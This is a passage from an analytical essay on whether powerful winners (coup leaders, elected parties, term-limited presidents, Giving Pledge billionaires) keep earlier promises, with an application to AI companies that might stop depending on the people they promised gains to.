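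A coup usually destroys much less than a revolution does. The officers take over an army that existed before them and may still split, in a country that still has parties, unions and churches. If Levitsky and Way are right, coup leaders should keep their promises more often than revolutionaries do, and some have kept them.

### Leaders who did hand over

The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship on 25 April 1974 promised an elected constituent assembly within a year, and the country voted on 25 April 1975. Some radical officers had urged people to cast blank ballots, but only about 7% of voters did, and moderate parties won most of the seats. However, the officers kept some power until 1982 through a council that could block laws.

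In Mali, Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew a one-party government in March 1991, after soldiers shot protesters. He set up a transitional body with a civilian majority, did not run in the presidential election, and handed power to the winner in June 1992.

Nelson Mandela is a different case because he came to office by winning an election, in 1994. He said he would serve one term, although the constitution allowed two, and he left in June 1999, aged 80. His party, the African National Congress, lost very little when he kept this promise. It won that year's election with about two-thirds of the vote, and his chosen colleague succeeded him.

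In Portugal and Mali, the people who wanted elections could still put pressure on the officers. Portugal's officers disagreed among themselves, and the parties had large followings. In Mali, the unions and students who had filled the streets in 1991 were still organised in 1992. Research on larger samples supports the idea that such pressure matters. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) combined global data on coups, protest and changes in democracy and found that autocratic rule is more likely when a coup happens without popular mobilisation, especially if the coup succeeds.

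Leaving power also has to be safe. Salou Djibo led a coup in Niger in 2010 and handed over to an elected president the next year, but he first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters, according to *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014). Touré could leave power without fear of prison, and Malians elected him president ten years later. A general who expects a trial has a strong reason to stay even if his promise to leave was sincere, and the people demanding that he leave may be the ones who want to try him.

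### Mali, Guinea and Gabon since 2020

After the next generation of Malian officers took power in the coup of August 2020, the new authorities announced an eighteen-month transition. Six years later, Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026) reported that there was still no timetable for a return to elected institutions.

In between, the officers made a second promise to get sanctions lifted. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc, had imposed heavy sanctions in January 2022 because the officers were not going to hold the promised election on time. That July it lifted the economic ones in return for a new timetable, with a presidential vote in February 2024. In September 2023 the government postponed the vote indefinitely. In 2025 it dissolved all political parties and gave its leader, Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term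 without an election. This is another form of Kydland and Prescott's patent problem. Once ECOWAS had lifted the sanctions, the officers already had what they wanted from the promise. To punish them for breaking it, ECOWAS would have had to assemble the same coalition again, and by 2025 Mali had left the bloc.

Mass protests preceded Mali's coups in both 1991 and 2020, so protests beforehand are not enough to make coup leaders hand over power. The two cases differed in what happened after the coup. Yekple and Mitkov report that Mali's rulers banned opposition protests after the 2020 coup, and that journalists, activists and civil society groups face harassment and intimidation.

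Guinea's Mamadi Doumbouya made the most explicit promise of the three. He overthrew President Alpha Condé in September 2021 and promised to return power to civilians. The transition charter barred him from standing for president. AfricaLog's *Guinée : Le serment du général Mamadi Doumbouya revient comme un boomerang* (2026) reports that he publicly swore, with his right hand raised, that he would not stand, and invited legal punishment if he broke the oath. In September 2025 his government held a referendum on a new constitution that omitted the ban. That December he won the presidency with more than 86% of the vote in an election without the main opposition parties, according to allAfrica's *Guinée* (2026).

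In the experiments, explicit promises were the most reliable, and Doumbouya's was very explicit. It was also backed by a written legal rule, which should have made it more reliable than a promise alone. But he controlled the process that replaced the rule. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* describes how courts in Guinea and Gabon then certified the coup leaders' victories, making military rulers constitutional presidents.

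General Brice Oligui Nguema took power in Gabon in August 2023 and promised to transfer it to a civilian government. He appointed loyalists to the offices that oversaw the new constitution, resigned from the army, and ran for president. On 12 April 2025 he won more than 90% of the vote. Thurston, in *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?*, counts this twenty-month transition among the fastest of the recent wave of coups, and remarks that elections of this kind would be the most appealing model for a coup leader who wanted to stay in power. Oligui Nguema literally kept his promise, since Gabon held an election and its president is no longer a soldier, but he disappointed those who expected someone else to govern.

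### How often coup leaders keep their word

Lenin and Castro are famous partly because they stayed in power. Few people outside Niger have heard of Salou Djibo, who handed over power after leading a coup there. A list of notorious broken promises shows that leaders can break them, but not how often they do. Estimating that requires counting all the coups in some period, including the little-known ones.

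In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) examined what followed coups between 1960 and 2004. Only 25% of the 167 coups up to 1990 led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 74% of the 43 coups from 1991 onwards. (A later version of the paper puts the second figure at two-thirds, according to The Monkey Cage's *Coups and democracy* (2012).) Because a coup leader can stay in power after an election, they also checked who governed afterwards. The leader was out of power after 78% of the earlier elections and 76% of the later ones. Multiplying these rates suggests that roughly 20% of coups before 1991 and 56% of those afterwards led to both an election and the leader's departure.

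The later figure fits an independent count reasonably well. *Military coups in Africa*, an article in The Conversation, describes 32 post-coup situations since 1989 that its author, a political scientist, examined with a colleague. The junta withdrew from executive power in half of them. Many of the countries where it withdrew could easily have ended up under lasting military rule.

Unlike those two counts, *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) records what the leaders had promised, though only for coups against democracies. Bermeo calls a coup "promissory" if its leaders publicly promised elections and a return to democracy. Seven of the 21 coups before 1989 were promissory, as were 11 of the 13 afterwards.

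Whether these leaders kept their word depends on what they are taken to have promised. Bermeo follows twelve promissory coups from 1990 to 2012. If the leaders promised an election, they almost always kept their word, since elections eventually took place after every coup except Haiti's in 1991, though the wait ranged from five months to more than six years. If they promised to give someone else a chance to govern, they kept their word a bit under half the time, since their opponents won five of the eleven elections and the coup-makers or their allies won six. If they promised a better democracy, they almost never kept their word, since only Lesotho later became substantially freer.

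The leaders who promised nothing are the more useful comparison, but Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* lists only two after 1989, in Fiji in 2000 and Thailand in 2014. (The article itself counts Fiji among the promisers, so it has twelve cases and the list has eleven.) Fiji held an election after sixteen months and Thailand after almost five years, while only seven of the eleven promisers held one within five years. Two cases are too few to establish that silence is a better sign than a promise, and Thailand's coup leader stayed on as prime minister after the vote. But the comparison gives no sign that promising made an election more likely.

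Promises and elections were both uncommon during the Cold War and both common after it, so pooling all the decades would probably lead to the opposite conclusion, that promisers were much more reliable than non-promisers. The most likely explanation for the change is that Western governments began to demand elections, which gave coup leaders one reason to promise them and a separate reason to hold them. If so, a promise was mainly evidence of the decade in which the coup took place.

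### What made them hold elections

Goemans and Marinov describe the coup leader's choice with a simple model. Staying in power is worth 1 to the leader and losing it is worth 0. An attempt to stay without an election succeeds with probability β, while an election produces policies that are worth *t* to the leader. The leader tries to stay if

β ≥ *t*

If β is 0.7 and *t* is 0.5, the leader stays in power. If donors then cut off the money that pays the soldiers, and β falls to 0.4, the same leader calls an election. In the model, what the leader announced on the day of the coup has no effect on either decision.

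After the Cold War, the countries most dependent on Western aid held elections soonest after a coup, whereas before 1991 aid made no difference. When Major Daouda Malam Wanké took over Niger in 1999, he quickly assured the European Union that elections would follow and asked for aid, which at the time paid for about 80% of the government's operating budget. *How to sell a coup* (Grewal and Kureshi, 2018), a study of military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, finds something similar for military aid. It argues that elections are one way for a coup leader to justify having taken power, and finds that leaders who ousted an elected government were less likely to hold them than other coup leaders, unless they had ties to American military aid. If so, the coups that do most damage to democracy are also the least likely to be followed by a vote, at least where the United States has no leverage.

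By contrast, the study in The Conversation closely examined twelve transitions in five countries and found that dependence on aid had no discernible influence. The cohesion of the army mattered most, followed by pressure from civil society. The findings may be compatible, since a moderate effect of aid could easily go undetected in twelve cases. Both studies also attribute the outcomes to what other people could do to the junta, or to what the wider army wanted, and not to the leader's sincerity.

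Outside pressure may also have changed who staged coups. Goemans points out that a plotter who expects to have to hold an election gains from a coup only if voters would choose policies the plotter prefers to the current ones. Plotters who don't expect voters to do so may not attempt a coup. Some of the high rate of elections after 1991 would then be due to coup leaders being people who expected elections to suit them. This effect would last only as long as plotters believed that donors would insist on elections.

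The African coups since 2020 suggest that coup leaders no longer hand over power. Yekple and Mitkov count eleven from 2020 to 2025 and cite Powell and Hammou's finding that between 2002 and 2020 the median coup leader gave up power after 22 days. Powell (2024) cautions in *The return of military regimes* that formally handing power to a civilian did not mean that the soldiers lost their influence. By March 2026, none of the eleven had brought back civilian rule in any sense that Yekple and Mitkov accept. These are not quite eleven independent failures, because some of the coups were against earlier juntas and Guinea-Bissau's was only a few months old, but the result is still far below 56%.

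They also observe that recent coup leaders often do not promise a return to elected government. If that becomes normal, a promise would be stronger evidence, because fewer of the leaders who mean to stay would make one.

### War and foreign threats

Many of these leaders faced real danger, and a defender could say that war rather than bad faith stopped them from keeping their promises. Russia was still at war with Germany when the Bolsheviks dissolved the Assembly. The United States organised an invasion of Cuba in 1961, Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and Mali's government is fighting a jihadist insurgency. Holding an election during a war can be dangerous or unfair, and most people who are promised elections would accept some delay.

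The order of events counts against this defence in the older cases. Fighting had begun in southern Russia by January 1918, but the large-scale civil war came months later. Castro was putting off elections two years before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Iran adopted its constitution nine months before Iraq attacked. The Bolsheviks had largely won their civil war by 1921 and Iran's war ended in 1988, but the rulers of both countries still didn't keep their promises. Touré held Mali's elections in 1992 even though rebels in the north had only just reached a peace agreement with the government. Guinea and Gabon had no comparable insurgency, yet their coup leaders stayed in power.

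The objection is stronger for Mali today, where insurgents control or threaten much of the countryside, but insecurity does not explain why the government had to dissolve every political party. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories Following Military Coups d'État* (2025) describes how coup leaders commonly justify emergency powers as temporary and then extend them repeatedly, sometimes indefinitely.

In Levitsky and Way's account, war also gives the new rulers a reason to postpone handing over power, and it destroys the organisations that could later have told them the reason no longer applied. The rulers partly bring the war on themselves by attacking so many interests so quickly. Whether war or bad faith is the likelier obstacle makes little difference to a forecast, and none of these leaders named anyone else who would decide when an emergency was over.

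### How far this applies to companies

A company that wins a decisive technology does not gain an army or prisons. Courts, tax authorities, journalists and competitors still operate, and employees who feel betrayed can resign and say why. The record of coups therefore probably overstates how thoroughly a commercial victory silences objections, unless the technology is so powerful that governments come to depend on the winner. A founder also risks less than a general by keeping a promise, since sharing profits means losing only money, while a general who steps down may end up in jail.

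The timing also differs, because Bermeo coded statements that coup leaders made just after seizing power, when they were trying to keep it. Castro in 1957 and Khomeini in 1978 are closer to a founder who makes promises years ahead, but they are hand-picked cases, and no count of revolutionaries' promises comparable to Bermeo's list of coups is available. The 56% figure therefore doesn't show how likely a company is to share its gains.

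In one respect, companies may be harder to hold to their word than juntas. Guineans could point to the oath Doumbouya had sworn and the election in which he broke it. A company's promise that its technology will benefit everyone usually has no date or amount, so people may never be able to say when the company broke it.

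## Political winners who can still be removed

Elected governments carry out most of their specific campaign promises. This is the strongest evidence against distrusting promises in general, because winning an election gives a party control of taxes, police and lawmaking, which it could use for purposes other than those it promised.

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 election pledges with what governments then did. The pledges came from 57 campaigns in the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine Western European countries. A statement counted as a pledge only if it committed the party to one specific action or outcome that researchers could later check. A promise to cut the basic rate of income tax from 20% to 15% would count, but "We support fair treatment for all" would not. The researchers checked each pledge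 against laws, decrees and budgets and classed it as fully, partially or not fulfilled. When seven of them separately classed the same 40 pledges, any two agreed 93% of the time on average.

The accepted manuscript of the paper (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers a slightly smaller sample in more detail. Parties that entered government at least partially fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. In Britain, where a single party held a majority in every government studied, the figure was 86%. Sweden's Social Democrats reached 87% while governing alone without a majority, compared with 68% for the coalition that followed them. Parties in coalitions were less likely to fulfill pledges even after the researchers adjusted for economic growth and time in office. Their estimates imply that if a party governing alone with a majority had an 80% chance of fulfilling a pledge, a party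 in a majority coalition would have a chance of about 58%.

So parties had the best record of keeping their promises when they shared the least power. Elected parties often break pledges because their governing partners block them, whereas the worry about a technology winner is that nobody will be able to block it. Evidently, power over policy doesn't have to make a winner less reliable, at least while voters can still remove it.

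### Whether parties promise only what is easy

A party could score well by promising things that were already planned or would have happened anyway, and some of this does happen. Of the 8,547 pledges, 755 were promises to leave something as it was, and governments kept 89% of those. Excluding them lowers the overall rate from 59% to 56%. The odds of fulfilling a pledge were about half as high for parties that had never governed as for incumbents, perhaps because incumbents promise projects already under way, or because newcomers don't know what is feasible. "Partially fulfilled" is a generous standard, since a party that promised to cut a tax rate to 15% and cut it to 17.5% would meet it.

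More seriously, a rate of 59% does not show how much a pledge should change anyone's forecast, because that also depends on how often governments do things they did not promise. Losing parties' pledges offer a rough comparison. In Germany, 45% of them were at least partly fulfilled, either because the winners had promised something similar or because hardly anyone objected. Across the whole sample, winners' pledges were fulfilled substantially more often than losers'. Winning parties therefore seem to steer policy towards what they promised, but they would have done some of it without promising.

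Thomson and colleagues reply that if parties promised only what they could easily deliver, they would promise less when they expected a coalition or a weak economy, and would then keep the same share of their promises as other parties. In fact, parties in those circumstances keep a smaller share. American Republicans regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. This evidence shows that parties do not fully adjust their promises to their circumstances, but not that the average pledge is difficult. Some pledges clearly were difficult, such as the British Conservatives' promises to privatise state companies.

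Election pledges are also more informative than promises about technology because parties make different ones. Before the Dutch election of 1994, Labour promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, and the Liberals promised to freeze them. Such direct contradictions are rare because parties mostly make promises on different subjects, but voters can still learn something from which party promised what. Few people object to a promise that a new technology will benefit everyone, but a promise to freeze welfare payments loses some votes as well as winning others, so a party that doesn't intend to keep it has less reason to make it.

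### Who can punish a broken pledge

Voters are cynical about politicians in general but better at judging particular promises. In an international survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises in 31 of 33 countries. Germany's governing parties at least partially fulfilled almost 80% of the 188 promises in their 2013 coalition agreement, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation, yet fewer than 13% of eligible voters believed it. (The parties wrote that agreement after the election, when each knew what the other would accept, so it was easier to keep than a manifesto.) But when researchers ask about a specific pledge, Thomson and colleagues report, people can often say correctly whether the government kept it, which they need to know to punish the party that broke it.

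Voters can punish a broken pledge severely. Before the British election of 2010, Liberal Democrat candidates signed a pledge to vote against any rise in university tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition as the junior partner, and its ministers backed a rise in the maximum fee from about £3,300 to £9,000. At the next election the party fell from 57 seats to 8. Many of its voters also disliked the coalition, so fees don't explain the whole loss.

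Voters can also forgive a broken promise. In 2022, Australia's Labor Party promised to keep legislated tax cuts that mainly favoured higher earners. In January 2024 it moved much of the benefit to people on lower and middle incomes, and the next year it won re-election with a larger majority. Most taxpayers gained from the change, so voters had little reason to punish the party.

A coalition partner can punish a broken agreement sooner than voters can, by bringing down the government. Courts seldom enforce election promises. In 2008 the High Court in London rejected a claim that Labour's manifesto obliged the government to hold a referendum on a European treaty, partly because it held that such promises were a political matter. Courts can do more by protecting the next election, for example by ruling against a government that postpones it.

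Parties also outlast their leaders. A new prime minister may feel no personal duty to keep a predecessor's promises, but will face the same voters and so has a practical reason to keep them.

### Why a contender might want to be removable

All this assumes that the winner has to face another election. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) shows why even a would-be autocrat, who might be expected to avoid elections, can gain from being removable.

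Myerson imagines an island whose ruler collects an income until a challenger defeats him. In Myerson's example, the income is 90 a year, challengers appear at random about once every five years, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. A leader needs captains to fight for him, and each battle costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning.

Captains will fight only for a sufficient reward. Given the cost of fighting, the risk of losing and the delay before they are paid, each captain in an even contest needs an income of at least

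5 × (0.05 + 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 2.5 a year

for as long as the leader rules. Thirty captains therefore cost 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15. Once he has won, he can go on paying them, keep 15 a year and have an even chance against each new challenger. That is worth

15 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100

to him. Or he can pay nobody, keep all 90, and lose to the next challenger because no one will fight for him. That is worth

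90 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 360

So he will cheat them. The captains can work this out before the battle, so they refuse to fight, and he never becomes ruler because he was free to break his promise.

Suppose instead that the captains meet regularly at a court, where they would notice if he cheated any of them and would then depose him at once. Cheating is now worth 0 and paying is still worth 100, so he pays. Because the captains expect this, they fight, and his prospects before the battle are worth 50 instead of nothing. A court that could only refuse to help him in the next battle would not be enough, since he could still collect the 360 in the meantime. Such a weak court works only when rivals are small, with at most about 16 captains in this example, and it could not deter him if no challenger were ever going to appear.

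Communication among the captains matters as much as force. When each captain deals with the leader alone and cannot see how he treats the others, the leader can cheat a few without alarming the rest, so he cannot credibly recruit anyone against a rival with more than about 12 captains. The court must also watch whom he recruits, because a leader who can freely replace his old supporters has no reason to pay them. Meng's *Accessing the State* reaches a related conclusion from a different model of dictatorship: institutions restrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state and so strengthen people who could challenge him.

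One limit of the model, when applied to promises made to the public, is that the court protects its own members. Myerson notes that a leader may be able to cheat outsiders without losing his courtiers' trust, and the island's peasants do not belong to the court. Outsiders are protected only if the courtiers would see a broken promise to outsiders as a warning that the leader might cheat them too. Myerson thinks this can happen when a leader has constantly proclaimed his obedience to a constitution while recruiting.

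Supporters can also misjudge a leader. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible terrorised their courtiers and sowed enough suspicion to stop them from acting together. Myerson treats such tyrants as exceptions that could arise only because their early supporters had false expectations. But the men who signed Castro's manifesto with him and later went into exile misjudged him in much the same way, so an observer can't infer that a leader is removable merely because intelligent people support him.

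### Lending to the English Crown

England's kings had a similar problem with their lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, which the lenders didn't get back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, made the government's promises believable. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, and the overthrow of two kings within forty years made the threat to remove another credible.

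Government debt grew from about £1 million (2–3% of national output) in 1688 to nearly £17 million (about 40%) in 1697. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders who feared default would normally have asked for higher interest as the debt grew.

North and Weingast doubt that wanting to borrow again gives a king enough reason to repay. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, with some major exceptions when a second source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. War could also lead a king to default, because a king who might not survive the year cared little about his credit afterwards.

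Later scholars have questioned how much the new rules achieved. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in private investors' returns, which should have fallen if property had suddenly become safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and moved with its wars. North and Weingast's own figures show the government paying 6.25% in 1707, although the Dutch could borrow at 4% even before the Revolution.

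The political scientist David Stasavage raised a more basic objection: a parliament able to block a default may still refuse to raise the taxes needed to repay its debts. He argues that lenders were more confident when Parliament was controlled by the Whigs, the party closer to London's financiers, than when it was controlled by the Tories. If so, the power to veto a default protected lenders mainly when they also had influence over the majority. That fits Myerson's model better than the view that good rules alone were enough.

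### Presidents who reach their term limits

Presidential term limits show how well a written rule can restrain someone already in power. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term was due to end between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached that point tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are left out. Leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. Forty of the 60 succeeded.

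None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They changed it, reinterpreted it or found a way around it.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |

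All 16 amendments to abolish presidential term limits passed, while 11 of the 15 to add just one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the presidents who tried to abolish the limits were the ones powerful enough to succeed.

Versteeg and colleagues found only one national court that had stopped a president's attempt to stay past a term limit. Colombia's Constitutional Court prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop its president but failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay, and a president who has chosen the judges may find it easier to win a ruling than a vote.

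Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, especially from alliances of parties, unions, students, business groups and clergy. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. An amendment gives opponents a visible target and a date, unlike a gradual change in how a president governs. But resistance can fail. In Cameroon, Paul Biya used force against riots in 2008, dozens of people died, and the amendment that let him stay in office passed.

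Courts may be able to do more when the public is already mobilised, as it was in Senegal. In 2023, after deadly protests, President Macky Sall decided against seeking a third term, but in February 2024 he postponed the election to choose his successor. The Constitutional Council overturned the delay, Senegal voted in March, and an opposition candidate won.

Counting only attempts also makes term limits look weaker than they are. If a third of presidents tried to stay and two-thirds of those succeeded, only about 22% overstayed. Some of the others never wanted to stay, but some gave up the idea because they expected to fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to remain in office but didn't try because he knew it would not work. A limit that people are ready to defend can succeed without any confrontation for researchers to record.

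Whether presidents obey a term limit also depends on how much they lose by obeying. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave for a while than one that bans them for life, because they can hope to return. Other parties can also grow stronger while the president is out of office.

### When the winner stops needing the people it promised

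These cases suggest that a promise made before winning predicts later conduct when the winner still depends on the people who received it. Dependence here means that these people can tell when the winner has broken the promise, act together, and remove the winner or withhold something the winner cannot get elsewhere. British voters could do this to the Liberal Democrats, and Myerson's captains can do it through their court, but James I's lenders had no comparable power over him.

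A winner can escape this dependence by finding a substitute for what its supporters provided, as Edward I did, or by eliminating its rivals, so that supporters have nobody else to turn to. It can also take control of the courts or election rules through which others would have removed it, or keep its supporters from learning how it treats everyone else.

A company could do some of this without breaking any law. If its technology earned enough to pay for further development, it would no longer need new investors. If the technology could do most of its employees' work, their threats to resign would have little effect. Customers could not leave if no rival sold anything comparable, and a government that relied on the technology for defence would hesitate to shut the company down. Success in AI could bring about all of these at once, so the company would face little pressure to keep its promise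 by the time the gains were large enough to share.

The public starts in a weaker position than any of these groups because it usually has no vote on who runs a company. A company can create something like a strong court by letting a mission guardian, a body that investors do not choose, dismiss its executives. Otherwise the public can influence the winner mainly through government. A state that can still tax and regulate the company could make it share its gains, but the public would then be relying on its power over the state rather than on the company's promises.

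## Founders who pledged to give their fortunes away

A very rich person depends on other people much less than a prime minister or a king does, so promises to give away a fortune show what happens when nobody can remove or sue the person who made them. The best-known is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, signers commit to give most of their wealth to charitable causes during their lifetimes or in their wills. The pledge is open only to people who are worth at least $1 billion or would be if they had given less away. Gifts to a signer's own foundation count, but political donations do not. The organisation calls the pledge a moral commitment, not a legally binding one, and does not police it.

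The pledge has no deadline other than the signer's death. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, signed in 2010 at the age of 26. If he lives to 90, nobody will be able to say before 2074 that he has broken the pledge. While alive, a signer who plans to leave everything to charity can behave exactly like one who plans to leave nothing, and so can a sincere procrastinator like the founder in Strotz's problem. Because a default becomes clear only after the signer has died, fear of exposure is a weak reason to give, though some signers will care how people remember them.

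The Prindle Institute's *Bill Gates and the Ethics of Personal Pledges* points out that people can revoke a personal pledge as easily as they make it, because nobody else has to consent. Parfit's Russian gave his wife a veto over revoking his pledge for this reason, but signers of the Giving Pledge don't give anyone that power.

### What signers have given so far

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the pledge's signers have given. It was written for the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research centre that works on inequality. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed. The report concentrates on the 57 from the United States who signed in 2010, because the public has had fifteen years to learn about them. Of these, 14 had died, 11 were no longer billionaires, and 32 still were. The combined wealth of those 32 had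 grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation.

To measure progress, Collins and colleagues divided what signers had given by the sum of their giving and their current wealth. Laura and John Arnold, who made their money in energy trading, had given $4.76 billion and still had $2.93 billion:

4.76 ÷ (4.76 + 2.93) ≈ 62%

None of the other 31 had reached half, and the average for the group was 17.8%. The table applies the same formula to some well-known signers, using the review's estimates. (MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, signed in 2019 and so is not one of the 32.)

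| Signer | Given ($ billion) | Still held ($ billion) | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura and John Arnold | 4.76 | 2.93 | 62% |
| MacKenzie Scott | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | 58 | 136 | 30% |
| Warren Buffett | 55 | 162 | 25% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | 9.8 | 173 | 5% |
| Larry Ellison | 1 | 162 | 1% |

Fortune (2025) reported that only nine of the 256 signers had followed through. That number appears to combine the Arnolds with eight signers who had died. But Collins and colleagues checked only 54 signers, made up of 32 living billionaires and 22 deceased Americans. They did not check the 11 former billionaires, although they think seven of them fell below a billion dollars largely through giving. Some of those seven have probably given away more than half their wealth too.

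Signers who have died are a better test, since they can no longer put off giving. Eight of the 22 (36%) met the pledge. One signer is unaccounted for, because the review's summary reaches 22 by counting Chuck Feeney, a founder of the retailer Duty Free Shoppers who gave away everything, separately from the eight who met the pledge and the 13 who did not. The full text and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's list of names both include him in the eight. The wealth totals cannot be right either, because 14 of the dead signers were supposedly worth $59 billion and all 22 only $43.4 billion.

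A more serious problem is that the formula seems to count bequests twice. For signers who had died, Collins and colleagues say they divided all giving, including bequests, by that giving plus wealth at death, which already includes the bequests. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left 90% of a fortune to charity would score 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or 47%, and fall short. They don't seem to have used the formula every time, since they credit the hotel heir Barron Hilton with 77% when it would give him less than 45%. Two of the signers they describe as falling short, David Rockefeller and the oilman George Mitchell, still do so without the double counting, at about 40% and 19%, but some of the others might pass. Some estates were also unsettled, including that of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who died in 2018 with $20 billion.

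Albert Ueltschi's will was better evidence of what he would do with his fortune than his pledge was. Ueltschi, who made his money training pilots, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, a month before he died. He had already moved about half his assets into trusts for his heirs, and his will left nothing to charity if there was no estate tax when he died. There was one, so charities got something, but he gave only about $400 million in all.

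### How much of this is default

The Giving Pledge lets signers give at death, so living signers have not broken it. Taryn Jensen, the organisation's interim lead, says that many signers have already met their commitments (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). She may be counting later signers, whom Collins and colleagues mostly didn't score, or gifts that those researchers couldn't see. Some donors give anonymously, and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose owners recommend grants) need not name their donors. But the organisation does not track who has given what, so outsiders cannot check her statement.

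A fortune can also grow faster than its owner gives it away. Suppose a fortune earns 10% a year and its owner gives away 5% of it at the end of each year. After 15 years, the owner has given away more than the original fortune but is almost twice as rich as at the start. Gifts then make up only 37% of gifts and remaining wealth combined. It takes 39 years from the start for that share to pass 50%.

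That helps explain low scores, but it is a weaker excuse for them, because the owner chose to give 5%. Scott received about $38 billion in her 2019 divorce and had given away almost $19 billion by the end of 2024. Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, has given about $1 billion, though he has been a donor for much longer.

The Institute for Policy Studies campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and cites the pledge's record in support. Collins gave away an inherited fortune, according to Fortune (2025). The institute published its data, so readers can check the sums. But its claim that the pledge is "unfulfillable" goes too far, because any living signer could arrange to fulfil it by writing a will.

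The predictive value of a signature is harder to judge. Only about 13% of American billionaires have signed, so a signature could be much more informative than a promise that nearly everyone makes. But Collins and colleagues did not score the billionaires who never signed. One of them, the investor George Soros, has given away 76% of his fortune, according to an estimate cited by Fortune (2026). Buffett, Gates and French Gates gave more than half of the $206 billion that the original signers have given, and all three were giving on a large scale before they created the pledge. A signature may therefore identify some people who were already generous without making anyone more generous.

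### Signers who left or changed the terms

Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* reports that Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed the pledge in 2019. His letter disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without a public explanation. Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports that Larry Ellison said in 2025 he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute. Newser adds that the change favours for-profit work. Ellison may believe this will do more good, but it also gives him more control.

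The investor Peter Thiel, who never signed, says he has encouraged signers to withdraw and that most he has talked to regret signing. Only four people joined in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The economist Cowen (2026) called the departures good news. Whether or not business is a better use of the money, these cases show that signers can leave whenever they like, with no penalty beyond some bad publicity. Most who lose interest will not need to leave, since they can stay on the list and give nothing.

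The organisation has also removed at least two signers, Sam Bankman-Fried after his arrest for fraud in 2022 and the banker T. Denny Sanford in 2023. Collins and colleagues left both out, so their results cover only people who remained in good standing.

### Buffett's two promises

Buffett died on 1 December 2026, worth about $160 billion according to *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had made two promises that an observer could compare with his conduct.

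In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) made the broader pledge that more than 99% of his wealth would go to philanthropy during his lifetime or at death. *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026) reports at least $66 billion donated and $157.5 billion left, which gives a score of 30%. Measured in shares, however, he had given away more than 60% of his 2006 holding in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, which fell from about 475,000 Class A shares that year to about 182,000 when he died. The score values each gift on the day he made it, although the shares he gave early would have been worth far more by 2026, so it makes early givers look less generous than they were.

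Warren Buffett made a narrower promise in 2006, to give shares to the Gates Foundation every year for the rest of his life, on certain conditions. In a 2023 Berkshire Hathaway statement, he wrote that his 2006 pledges would continue until his death and that the recipients still met all the conditions. In June 2026 he paused the gift. *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) cites a report that he wanted to see the results of a review of the foundation's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In July he gave the shares to four foundations connected with his family and none to the Gates Foundation, which had received more than $47 billion from him by then.

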